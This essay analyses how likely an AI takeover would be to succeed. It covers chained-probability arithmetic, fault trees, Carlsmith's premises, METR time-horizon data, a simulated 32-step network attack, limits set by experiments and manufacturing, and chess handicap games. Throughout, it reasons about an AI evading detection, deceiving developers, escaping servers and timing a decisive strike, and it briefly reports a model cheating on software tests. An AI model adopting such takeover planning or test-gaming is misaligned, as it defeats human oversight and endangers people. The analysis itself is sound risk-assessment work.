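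Successful steps can also give an AI away, as when a purchase goes through and an auditor later asks who made it. If each successful step carries a 1% chance of ending the attempt, the 73% chance of success falls to about 60%. Carrying out the steps more reliably would not remove that loss.

### Many small bets and one strike

Some plans depend on the total of many results, so no single result is essential. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning any one round of a contest. This small edge adds up over many rounds, so the AI would win a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time. If it had to win twenty rounds in a row with the same skill, its chance would be about one in 156,000.

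Averaging helps only a player who can survive the early losses. A gambler who starts with $k$ units, stakes one unit at a time on even-money bets and wins 55% of them will eventually go broke with probability $(0.45/0.55)^k$. That is 82% with one unit, 13% with ten and under 2% with twenty. The bets also have to be independent. An AI that rents computers from forty companies under one false identity has in effect placed a single bet, because one investigator could close all forty accounts.

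The early part of most takeover stories resembles the long match. An AI that trades shares, rents servers and writes to possible helpers can lose many times, as long as no loss reveals what it is doing. An open attack on a government is like a single round. Earlier winnings may improve the AI's odds by paying for better weapons or information, but it still gets only one attempt. If an AI has a 95% chance of accumulating resources and then a 70% chance of winning a decisive strike, its overall chance of success is about 67%.

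This favours plans that delay or avoid the irreversible step. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* follows such a plan, but the simultaneous strike in *AGI Ruin* leaves no room to recover from a failure. If the machinery failed in half the world's cities, the survivors would know what had happened, and the AI would have lost the secrecy the plan depended on.

### Fault trees and premises

Safety engineers use fault trees to show how separate events combine to cause an accident. The accident goes at the top, and its possible causes branch out below. An AND gate means all the causes beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents such a tree for an AI that improves itself, gains a decisive strategic advantage and causes a global catastrophe.

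Near the top of Barrett and Baum's tree, six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to occur: an AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself, someone builds the AI that starts the process, containment fails, human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them. They assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the values highly uncertain.

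Lower down, a condition can come about in more than one way. For example, several kinds of project could build the first self-improving AI, and one is enough. Having several routes can also help the defenders. Containment might work by restricting the AI's hardware and software, enhancing human abilities or having other AIs keep it in check. If any one of these works, the AI does not get its advantage.

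A plan is disjunctive if any one of several routes would work. Suppose the AI has three separate routes to control, each with a 36% chance of working, the same as the twenty-step plan without retries. The chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.64^3$, or about 74%, but only if the AI can try all three. If each failed route has a 30% chance of exposing the AI and preventing further attempts, the figure drops to 59%. And if every route begins with the same escape from the developer's servers, which works 60% of the time, the total can't exceed 60% however many routes there are.

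Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many different paths lead to the same outcome, so only one of them has to work. This argument is stronger if the paths are separate, so that a failure on one leaves the others open. But nearly all the paths in the published stories require the AI to deceive its developers and to keep its hardware running.

Carlsmith took a chain of premises and estimated the chance that each would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

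| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
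| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities multiply to about 5%. Only one of them, the 40% for permanent disempowerment, bears directly on whether AI would succeed in taking control. Replacing it with 100% would raise the product to about 13%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

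That 40% covers the combined efforts of all the systems that seek power, so it is not the chance that one AI's plan works. It also assumes that these systems have already done enormous damage. Carlsmith stresses that the danger does not require one AI to dominate the rest. Many competing systems could together leave humans with no power.

### Doubt about the premises and luck in the plan

A 40% chance that a takeover attempt succeeds can describe two different situations. Each attempt might be a separate gamble that succeeds 40% of the time. Ten attempts would then have a 99.4% chance of including at least one success, and people would learn little from a failed attempt about how the next would go. Or AIs of that kind might either always win or always lose, and people are 40% confident that they would win. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then still only 40%, and a single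 failure would show that such AIs always lose.

Carlsmith's estimates mostly express doubt of this second sort, about what is true. Whether anyone can build a sufficiently powerful system by 2070 is a question about engineering, not a step in the AI's plan that requires luck. The same is true of Barrett and Baum's condition that superintelligence is possible. A low total such as 5% is therefore not evidence that a misaligned superintelligence would probably fail, because someone could assign 5% to the whole chain and still believe that such an AI, if it existed, would almost always win.

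Actual estimates mix uncertainty about the facts with luck. A person who gives the AI a 70% chance of success may be unsure how good security will be and also think the result depends partly on luck. Better information could reduce the doubt about security, for both people and the AI, but the luck would remain until somebody changed the plan or the defences.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Someone commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy when they divide an outcome into many stages, give each a moderate probability, multiply them and conclude that the outcome is very unlikely. His best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying six stages with roughly a 50% chance at each.

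People who multiply probabilities across stages tend to choose moderate numbers even for stages that are nearly certain. Over six stages, 90% each gives 53%, 80% gives 26% and 70% gives 12%, so slightly underestimating every stage makes the final probability much too low. They also tend to leave out other routes to the same outcome. Above all, they fail to revise their later estimates in light of the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four stages that seemed likely to eliminate him is probably stronger than they thought, so his chances at the fifth are better than they looked at the start.

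The twenty-step plan can be more likely to succeed when the same condition affects every step. Suppose half of all AI companies are alert and half are lax, and nobody knows which kind this one is. At an alert company each step works 90% of the time, and at a lax company every step works. Before the plan begins, any given step has a 95% chance of working, as before. But the AI completes all twenty steps about 56% of the time, compared with 36% when the steps were independent. Once ten steps have worked, the company is probably lax, and the eleventh step has a more than 97% chance of working.

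Carlsmith guarded against part of this problem by making each premise conditional on the ones before it, and he added an appendix on the pitfalls of arguments with many steps. His total could still be too low if his individual estimates are too cautious. His later increase from 5% to over 10% is consistent with this, though he may have had other reasons for it.

Yudkowsky's objection has limits. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for any number of stages, and a long conjunction can be very unlikely even when the estimates are honest. Calling a calculation an instance of the fallacy does not show which estimate is wrong, so a defender of the Sable story who rejects the product needs to give better estimates for the steps. A critic who multiplies twenty chances as if they were independent needs to argue that they are.

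### Time horizons and half-lives

METR's tests give some evidence about how success declines as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon.

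Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) sets out. Perhaps an AI has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, counted in the time a human would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life:

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

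Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The twenty-step plan without retries follows the same rule, and its chance of success halves about every 13.5 steps. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks that the AI must all get right, and that AI systems at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

Under this model, the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. It was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, attributed the gap to a flatter success curve. Its reason was that Opus 4.5 did unusually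 well on the longer tasks, which describes the gap but doesn't fully explain it.

How METR draws the curve may explain part of this. Its logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few silly mistakes there make the whole curve flatter. That lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested this on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had made all the curves slightly too flat, and the figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

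Two tasks that each take a person two hours may also differ in how hard they are for an AI. Averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens the curve even if the AI's failure rate is constant within each task. As with the alert and lax companies, the AI fails at the hard tasks early on, so the tasks it is still succeeding at tend to be the ones it finds easy.

Ord noted this possibility in 2025, but an analysis by Hamilton (2026) later persuaded him that the failure rate really does fall as a task goes on. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall, and found that the rate fell for every model and fell more steeply for humans. If the fall is real, anyone who has got through the first part of a job has probably understood it and will probably finish. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result but was still puzzled by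 Opus 4.5, whose curve in Hamilton's analysis had much the same shape as those of other models.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a flat curve of this kind is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task, so it can't be used to tell which is happening. Running the same task several times gives more information. If an AI always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, two runs of the same task will always have the same result. If each run instead has an independent 50% chance of success, two runs will have the same result only half the time. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in METR's data, all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

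Zhao used such repeated runs and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during a task. For five leading models on the original tasks, the rate appeared to rise. On the newer set of tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and the rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The results also rest on assumptions that the data cannot test, including that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. They give some reason to doubt that the failure rate falls during a task, but are only weak evidence that it rises.

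How much a retry helps depends on why the step failed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Another try helps only with the mixed third. In the twenty-step plan, suppose half of the 5% failure rate per step comes from bad luck and half from steps that the AI cannot do. Unlimited retries with no penalty for failure would then raise the plan's chance of success from 36% to only 60%. The AI could do better by choosing steps within its abilities, but it would have to know which steps those are.

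In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss used a model from educational testing to estimate how much equally long tasks vary in difficulty. He concluded that the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task might be about a tenth of METR's estimate. A statistician working with METR replied that his own model of this kind gave a horizon about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty. Since two careful analyses can disagree this widely about the 80% horizon, estimates of the 99% horizon deserve little trust.

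A takeover plan may well need steps that reliable. In Ord's original model, the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November update, puts the 50% horizon of leading models at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. But the horizon has become hard to measure. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

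It is also unclear whether a takeover counts as one long task. METR does not treat a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could do them side by side. A plan that divides into short pieces, which the AI can check and redo, may be much easier than its total length suggests. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a compatible reading of the data, in which a task's length measures its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures a player's strength. A week-long task would then be harder than five day-long ones, and there would be no reason to calculate its success rate by multiplying theirs. Some parts of a takeover would be harder to divide, such as keeping a false story consistent for months among people who compare notes.

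### A chain of 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute has a test that is closer to the worked example, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, a later checkpoint (a saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, these results would correspond to success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step, counting any retries. At those rates, the AI would complete the twenty-step plan 47% and 73% of the time. Because small gains at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing a long chain, an AI can go within a few months from rarely finishing one to usually finishing it. But ten runs is a small sample, and two equally capable models could easily differ by three successes.

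Finished runs measure whether the AI can do the steps, but the limit in the worked example came from exposure. To estimate $d$, researchers would also have to count how many failed steps set off an alarm and how often a defender would have responded in time to stop the attack. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard this counting can be. In its summary (2026), METR reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. That rate measures how often the model cheated and was noticed. To work out the chance that cheating is noticed, METR would also need to know about the cheating it missed.

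## Experiments, manufacturing and other work that takes time

The simulated 32-step attack took place on computers, where an AI can repeat a failed step within seconds. Taking over the world would also require physical work by the time the AI stopped relying on people for electricity and chips. Repeating a failed physical step can take weeks, because the AI would have to wait for cells to grow or machine parts to arrive.

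### Research needs more than researchers

James Fodor complained in *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios* (2022) that the best-known takeover accounts pay little attention to how long experiments, manufacturing and similar work take. As he reads them, they assume that the pace of science depends mainly on how many researchers there are and how intelligent they are. But scientists publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, and he sees no clear sign that progress has sped up. He thinks many fields can't advance until researchers have better data, which depends on instruments, or until someone has had an idea that later work needs. Researchers often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that it became possible only once the earlier work it depended on had been done.

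He makes a similar argument about weapons. New ones require precision factories, specific materials, repeated testing and skills people learn only by doing the work. Lockheed Martin took about fifteen years to get the F-35 fighter from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI might not care whether its inventions were safe, but it would need them to work the first time, so it would still have to test them.

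Lockheed has also worked much faster than that, designing and building the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War. *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin* on the forum LessWrong, lists this among several very quick projects, along with Moderna's COVID vaccine, whose first batch came 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But these projects built on decades of earlier work, and the essay argues that entirely new technologies take much longer. It counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced aircraft, and 36 years from early laboratory work on mRNA vaccines to a mass-produced one. It therefore predicts that an AI would need at least thirty years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

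These intervals depend heavily on the starting point chosen. The essay counts forty years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. A commenter pointed out that some of the other technologies, such as submarines, advanced slowly because few people had a pressing reason to work on them. The historical record is a poor guide to the shortest time new technologies could have taken, because the societies that developed them mostly had other priorities.

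Fodor's figure for scientific papers can also be read in more than one way. A commenter on his essay replied that effort must matter a great deal, because in many industries prices and performance improve predictably with investment and effort, a pattern known as the experience curve. *Contra EY* cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that fits both views, since more effort does produce more progress but each further gain takes more effort. The density of computer chips grew at a steady exponential rate after 1971, but by the time of their study, keeping up that rate took 18 times as much research effort.

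Research effort in that study grew by 6.8% a year, a rate at which a thousandfold rise takes about a century. AI systems might add that much thinking within a few years. If progress depended only on thinking, there would be an enormous burst of it before the rising difficulty caught up. But the spending behind the eighteenfold rise also bought laboratories and equipment. Nobody has seen what happens when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and the number of laboratories stays the same.

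Fodor has a stronger case against using AlphaZero as a model of research. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play Go better than any human after about a day of games against itself. Fodor notes that its developers spent far longer than a day creating it, and that Go has fixed rules, complete information and a clear winner. Scientists can't learn what a new material does by playing games against themselves. AlphaZero could generate as much perfect data as its computing power allowed, but most sciences have no such source.

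### A limit on the speed-up

Suppose a share $f$ of a project's time goes on thinking, and the rest goes on work that runs at its own pace. If thinking becomes $s$ times faster and nothing else changes, a project that used to take one unit of time now takes $(1-f) + f/s$. It has therefore become faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law. Suppose thinking takes up eight years of a ten-year project. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than people would finish the thinking in about three days, but the other two years of work would remain, so the whole project would go only about five times faster. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people would save less than three more days.

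Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the same limit with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their book. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, only 2.5 times faster than before. They accept that a civilisation whose members thought a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster.

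The formula assumes that faster thinking leaves the rest of the work unchanged. If the AI can also make that part $r$ times faster, by needing fewer experiments or running them more quickly, then $(1-f)$ becomes $(1-f)/r$. For a project that takes people ten years, and an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster, the results are:

| Share of the time spent thinking | Other work unchanged | Other work 3 times faster | Other work 10 times faster |
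|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 20 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 2 years | 8 months | 11 weeks |
| 95% | 6 months | 9 weeks | 3 weeks |

Once thinking is this fast, the total time depends almost entirely on how much other work there is and how far the AI can reduce it. Some of that work is easier to cut than an experiment. For example, part of the fifteen years a fighter takes is spent waiting for budgets and approvals. Another commenter on Fodor's essay noted that AI would also speed up tasks such as building tools and gathering evidence.

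### Fewer and faster experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that thinking can replace many experiments. Sometimes the answer is already in old observations, and a better mind would notice it. An AI could also look for a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once and combine the results. It could put several experiments into one and separate their effects in the data afterwards. If it had ten plausible guesses about how something worked, it might skip the test and build a device that would function whichever guess was correct.

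People already work this way when experiments are expensive. Software engineers can change a program easily, so they release versions that don't quite work and fix them later. Engineers who build space probes can't do that, so they spend much longer getting the design right, and they fit general-purpose instruments so that scientists can try new ideas without another launch.

Running experiments side by side saves time only when they don't need each other's results. A thousand week-long experiments take 19 years one after another, but ten weeks in ten rounds of a hundred. If forty week-long experiments each depend on the one before, they take forty weeks no matter how many laboratories the AI controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this point about medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks a large project such as curing a cancer may have a minimum length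 that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

Better hypotheses can shorten such a sequence. One of Fodor's commenters imagined a superintelligence that starts with a million carefully chosen hypotheses, all consistent with the existing evidence. If they are equally likely and each experiment has two possible results, it takes about twenty well-designed experiments to find the correct one. The AI could in principle run all twenty at once, but an experiment often needs a material or instrument that only an earlier experiment can provide. The method also fails if the truth is not among the million hypotheses, which is a real danger in a field with little data.

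Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after they had improved their methods and equipment. The late acceleration supports the argument, but the project still took thirteen years, and for most of that time the better methods were not ready. An AI might have developed them sooner, though it too would have had to build and test sequencing machines.

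Their other main example is general relativity. They say eight years passed before astronomers tested Einstein's theory on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919, though Einstein completed the theory only in 1915. They argue that the wait did not delay real scientific progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not, and careful thinkers could see that it was correct.

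General relativity is a case that strongly favours thought over experiment. Astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit long before Einstein needed the data, and the theory describes gravity with a few compact equations. A biologist who wants to know how a new molecule behaves inside a cell usually has no such data to draw on, and must allow for thousands of other molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the need for data may limit how fast an AI can act, though they expect this limit to be much weaker than most people imagine.

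### New machines without trial and error

Experiments are probably most necessary for kinds of machines that nobody has built. One example is the self-replicating microscopic machinery in *AGI Ruin*, which has to work with little or no testing. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, another LessWrong essay, argues that this is impossible at present. An AI can learn from far less data than people need, but according to the essay, nobody has measured some of the necessary facts about how such machinery interacts with itself and its surroundings. To get them, the AI would need good laboratories to build prototypes and report in detail how each one failed.

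An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time. The essay argues that this success depends on earlier testing, because the engineer uses parts whose behaviour other people have already studied thoroughly. There is no comparable set of well-studied parts for non-biological nanomachines.

An AI might still be able to skip the measurements by simulating everything, since physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter very well. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, examined this kind of machinery and asked whether an AI could invent it quickly. The writer says the investigation covers one proposed method and does not refute AI risk as a whole.

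Some calculations are too large to carry out even when the physical laws are known. An exact quantum description of 28 electrons, the number in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, needs $10^{3 \times 28} = 10^{84}$ numbers, even on a grid with only ten points in each direction. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, which need much less computation but are less accurate.

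One important property they calculate is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and how a transistor behaves. A common quick method can get the gap wrong by a factor of two. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while that of a more accurate method grows with the fourth power. If the quick method takes one minute for 100 electrons on some supercomputer and the accurate one takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons the quick method would take nearly two years and the accurate one about 19,000 years. The accurate method can still miss the measured value by several per cent.

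People are still finding better approximations, and an AI might find more. It also wouldn't need to simulate a whole machine atom by atom. A commenter on the nanobot essay compared this to chip design, where engineers simulate the physics of a single transistor in detail and then treat it as a simple component in a larger circuit. Only the basic parts would need calculations that take a lot of computing power. This could remove the need for much of the testing, but the AI would still have to know that its approximation was reliable for a part nobody had made.

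The most forceful reply is a comment that appears to be by Yudkowsky. He recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold, which means predicting the three-dimensional shape a chain of amino acids will take. He thought this was the hardest step towards advanced nanotechnology, and claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins chosen to be predictable. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general. He argues that the reasoning in the nanobot essay would have led someone in 2008 to conclude that AlphaFold was impossible.

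That is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI cannot calculate. Another comes from *Contra EY*, which in 2022 listed things AlphaFold could not do, including predicting how proteins combine with one another and with other kinds of molecules. Two years later, AlphaFold 3 made both kinds of prediction, although they were not always accurate.

But AlphaFold relied on experiments. It learned from a large collection of protein structures that biologists had determined in laboratories over several decades. It shows what an AI can do when people have already done the experiments, and nobody has built a comparable collection for self-replicating machines. *Making Nanobots* adds that a protein's shape does not reveal everything it does, and that proteins are an easier case than new machinery because they all consist of the same few building blocks.

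Yudkowsky's side has a better argument, which is that engineers can choose designs that don't rely on anything hard to predict, as Heninger's pinball players do, while scientists have to explain whatever nature provides. One commenter supports this by quoting Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology. Engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel or pull a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics, and then make the structure stronger than it needs to be. Similarly, nobody can predict the swirls in turbulent water inside a pipe, but the water still comes out of the tap.

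The essay agrees that engineers do this, but argues that they usually find reliable designs through experiments. Water pipes are simple, but making a dependable transistor took a great deal of laboratory work. The argument seems right for the first few parts of a new technology, and less so once those parts are well understood.

The commenter who quotes Drexler would not bet either way, at even odds, on whether a superintelligence could build nanobots without any earlier experiments, but if forced to choose would bet that it could. The two sides are closer than they first appear, because the essay accepts that an AI could eventually build nanobots, if they are possible, and mainly claims that people could deliberately delay this by years. That delay would be shorter if factories and robots became general enough to run new experiments with little human help.

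### Factories and hands

An AI with a finished design still needs someone or something to make it. In a comment reprinted in *Contra EY*, a LessWrong user objects to the suggestion that the AI could take over an automated factory, because no factory can simply switch to making something completely different. Automated factories make specific products, and people have to adjust the machines, bring in raw materials and often assemble or test the results. Even a factory with the right equipment takes about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished computer chips. The commenter can easily imagine a superintelligence shortening this, but wonders whether it would take ten weeks or one. Faster production would also need new machines, which take time to build.

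*Contra EY* extends the point to whole supply chains. Even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, railways, ships and power stations. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would have to replace this sort of network for its own chips and electricity. A commenter replied that someone who needs only a few pencils can make them without building an entire industry. This is a fair answer for a one-off device, but much less convincing for an AI's own hardware, which wears out and would need to be replaced for as long as the AI wanted to run.

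Until robots can do this work, the AI depends on people to do it, and good advice may not make them much more capable. Leading language models had already outscored experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting biological experiments when Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models would help beginners do the physical work. They randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a laboratory with or without AI help. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

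If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people and five. Such small numbers can't show that the AI's help was useless. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the AI could have almost doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The models also date from mid-2025, and later ones may give better help. The trial included no experienced technicians, whom an AI attempting a takeover would probably prefer to hire. But the result does undermine the assumption that high scores on written tests translate directly into success in the lab.

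Machines may reduce the need for skilled manual work. The discussion of *Making Nanobots* includes part of a 2018 talk by the biologist Dan Gibson, whose team had built a prototype that made drugs and vaccines automatically. He said it did in one or two days what had once taken laboratories weeks or months. If the machine does what he described, it makes one kind of laboratory work many times faster, which is the change that matters most in the formula. But it makes known kinds of molecules using a procedure that biologists already understood, and it does not perform every experiment that a new technology would need.

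Secrecy also affects the pace. One commenter on *Contra EY* expects an AI with human cooperation to do research significantly faster than people can, but thinks having to hide might slow it down a lot. An AI that people trusted could get a hundred laboratories by asking for them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 can build robots openly because the country wants them.

### Estimates for particular technologies

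Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production, and Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a project that is waiting for an experiment gains little from better thinking. He names five things that limit what intelligence can add:

- the speed of the outside world, including experiments
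- the need for data that nobody has yet collected
- the complexity of some systems, which makes them hard to predict
- constraints from people, such as laws and reluctance to change
- the laws of physics

His essay is about the benefits of AI, and some of these limits would affect a misaligned AI differently. It could ignore laws on testing new drugs, for example, but would still have to wait for cells to grow.

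Amodei expects these limits to loosen as AI finds ways around them, but not to disappear. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The formula gives a tenfold speed-up if thinking becomes almost instantaneous and a tenth of the original time remains. A LessWrong commenter doubted that anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks were unavoidable. That doubt seems reasonable for a general list, since whether a bottleneck can be avoided may differ for every technology.

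*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, accepts that AI may improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will be and hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. It suggests taking one technology at a time, specifying how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they can use, and then estimating how long they would take to build it. The AIs in such an estimate need not be superintelligent. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs could not, it would remain unclear whether smarter ones could.

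People have sometimes predicted technologies well by this sort of reasoning. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI says that it chose its successful examples to make the point, and that a full list of failures might make the track record look much worse.

The paper identifies only one public estimate of this kind, by Damon Binder. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks. At four weeks per doubling, it would grow a thousandfold in about forty weeks. So physical work does not always take decades. But Binder's estimate assumes plentiful robots, and an AI that still depends on people would have to get them first.

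Estimates of how long takeover itself would take are mostly guesses. One of Fodor's commenters put the time from roughly human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots at between one day and five years. A commenter on *Contra EY* doubted that people would survive for more than a year after the release of an AI that could plan as well as most accountants. *Contra EY* also expects the AI to win, but only after at least thirty years. In its imagined scenario, the AI spends those decades persuading people to let it run the world's supply chains, and attacks only when it no longer needs people.

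## Winning from a position of few resources

An AI attempting a takeover would start with almost nothing of its own. People own the computers it runs on, the power stations that supply them and every factory it might want to use. It would have to make up for this with skill, at least until it acquired resources. Chess offers a way to measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because a strong player can start the game without one of their pieces and see whether they still win.

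### Stockfish without its queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has used a comparison with chess to argue that there is little point in discussing how humanity would fight a superhuman AI. But titotal points out in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023) that chess players have long made games between unequal opponents fair by giving odds, which means that the stronger player removes some of their own pieces.

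titotal, the physicist who examined "diamondoid" nanobots, has a rating of roughly 1100. A chess master has about 2200, Magnus Carlsen had 2853, and the engine Stockfish 14 has an estimated 3549. In the standard formula, a player rated $D$ points below an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

titotal was rated 2,449 points below Stockfish, which gave titotal about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an equal game. titotal then played Stockfish at full strength, but with various pieces missing from Stockfish's side.

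| Stockfish played without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| a knight | lost every game |
| a rook | about 20 losses before the first draw, and about 30 more games before the first win |
| two bishops | won two of four |
| its queen | won about nine in ten |

The extra queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to titotal, who won with a simple method of avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual count of piece values, titotal began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. In a 2025 forum discussion, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on handicap engines, advises the side with less material to avoid even exchanges, because trailing by 9 to 8 is better than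 trailing by 5 to 4.

An extra rook helped much less than its nominal value suggests, because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had often won back most of that advantage. People could have the same problem with armies and courts that act only after someone has noticed an attack.

titotal concludes that for any task there is some shortage of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Anyone who argues that the cleverer side always finds a way should also have expected Stockfish to win without its queen. titotal admits that the games say very little about how large the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered.

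### Leela at the same handicap

Several people objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for this test. It chooses moves by assuming that its opponent will make the best possible reply. When it starts a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so this method gives it little help in choosing moves that a human would find difficult. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, thought this was the only reason titotal got the result. Another commenter, rated about 2100 on the website Lichess, had beaten Stockfish 16 on the first attempt when given an extra rook, but described getting crushed by a version of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, even with an extra queen.

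Leela's developers have trained versions of it to play with missing pieces. Lichess explains their strategy using rock-paper-scissors. A player who throws at random can't be exploited, but gains no advantage over an opponent who always throws rock. Throwing paper every time beats that opponent, at the risk that they notice and switch to scissors. These versions of Leela take the same kind of risk to exploit the way people play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis by one of Leela's opponents, compares playing against it to playing chess while tired and making one blunder after another.

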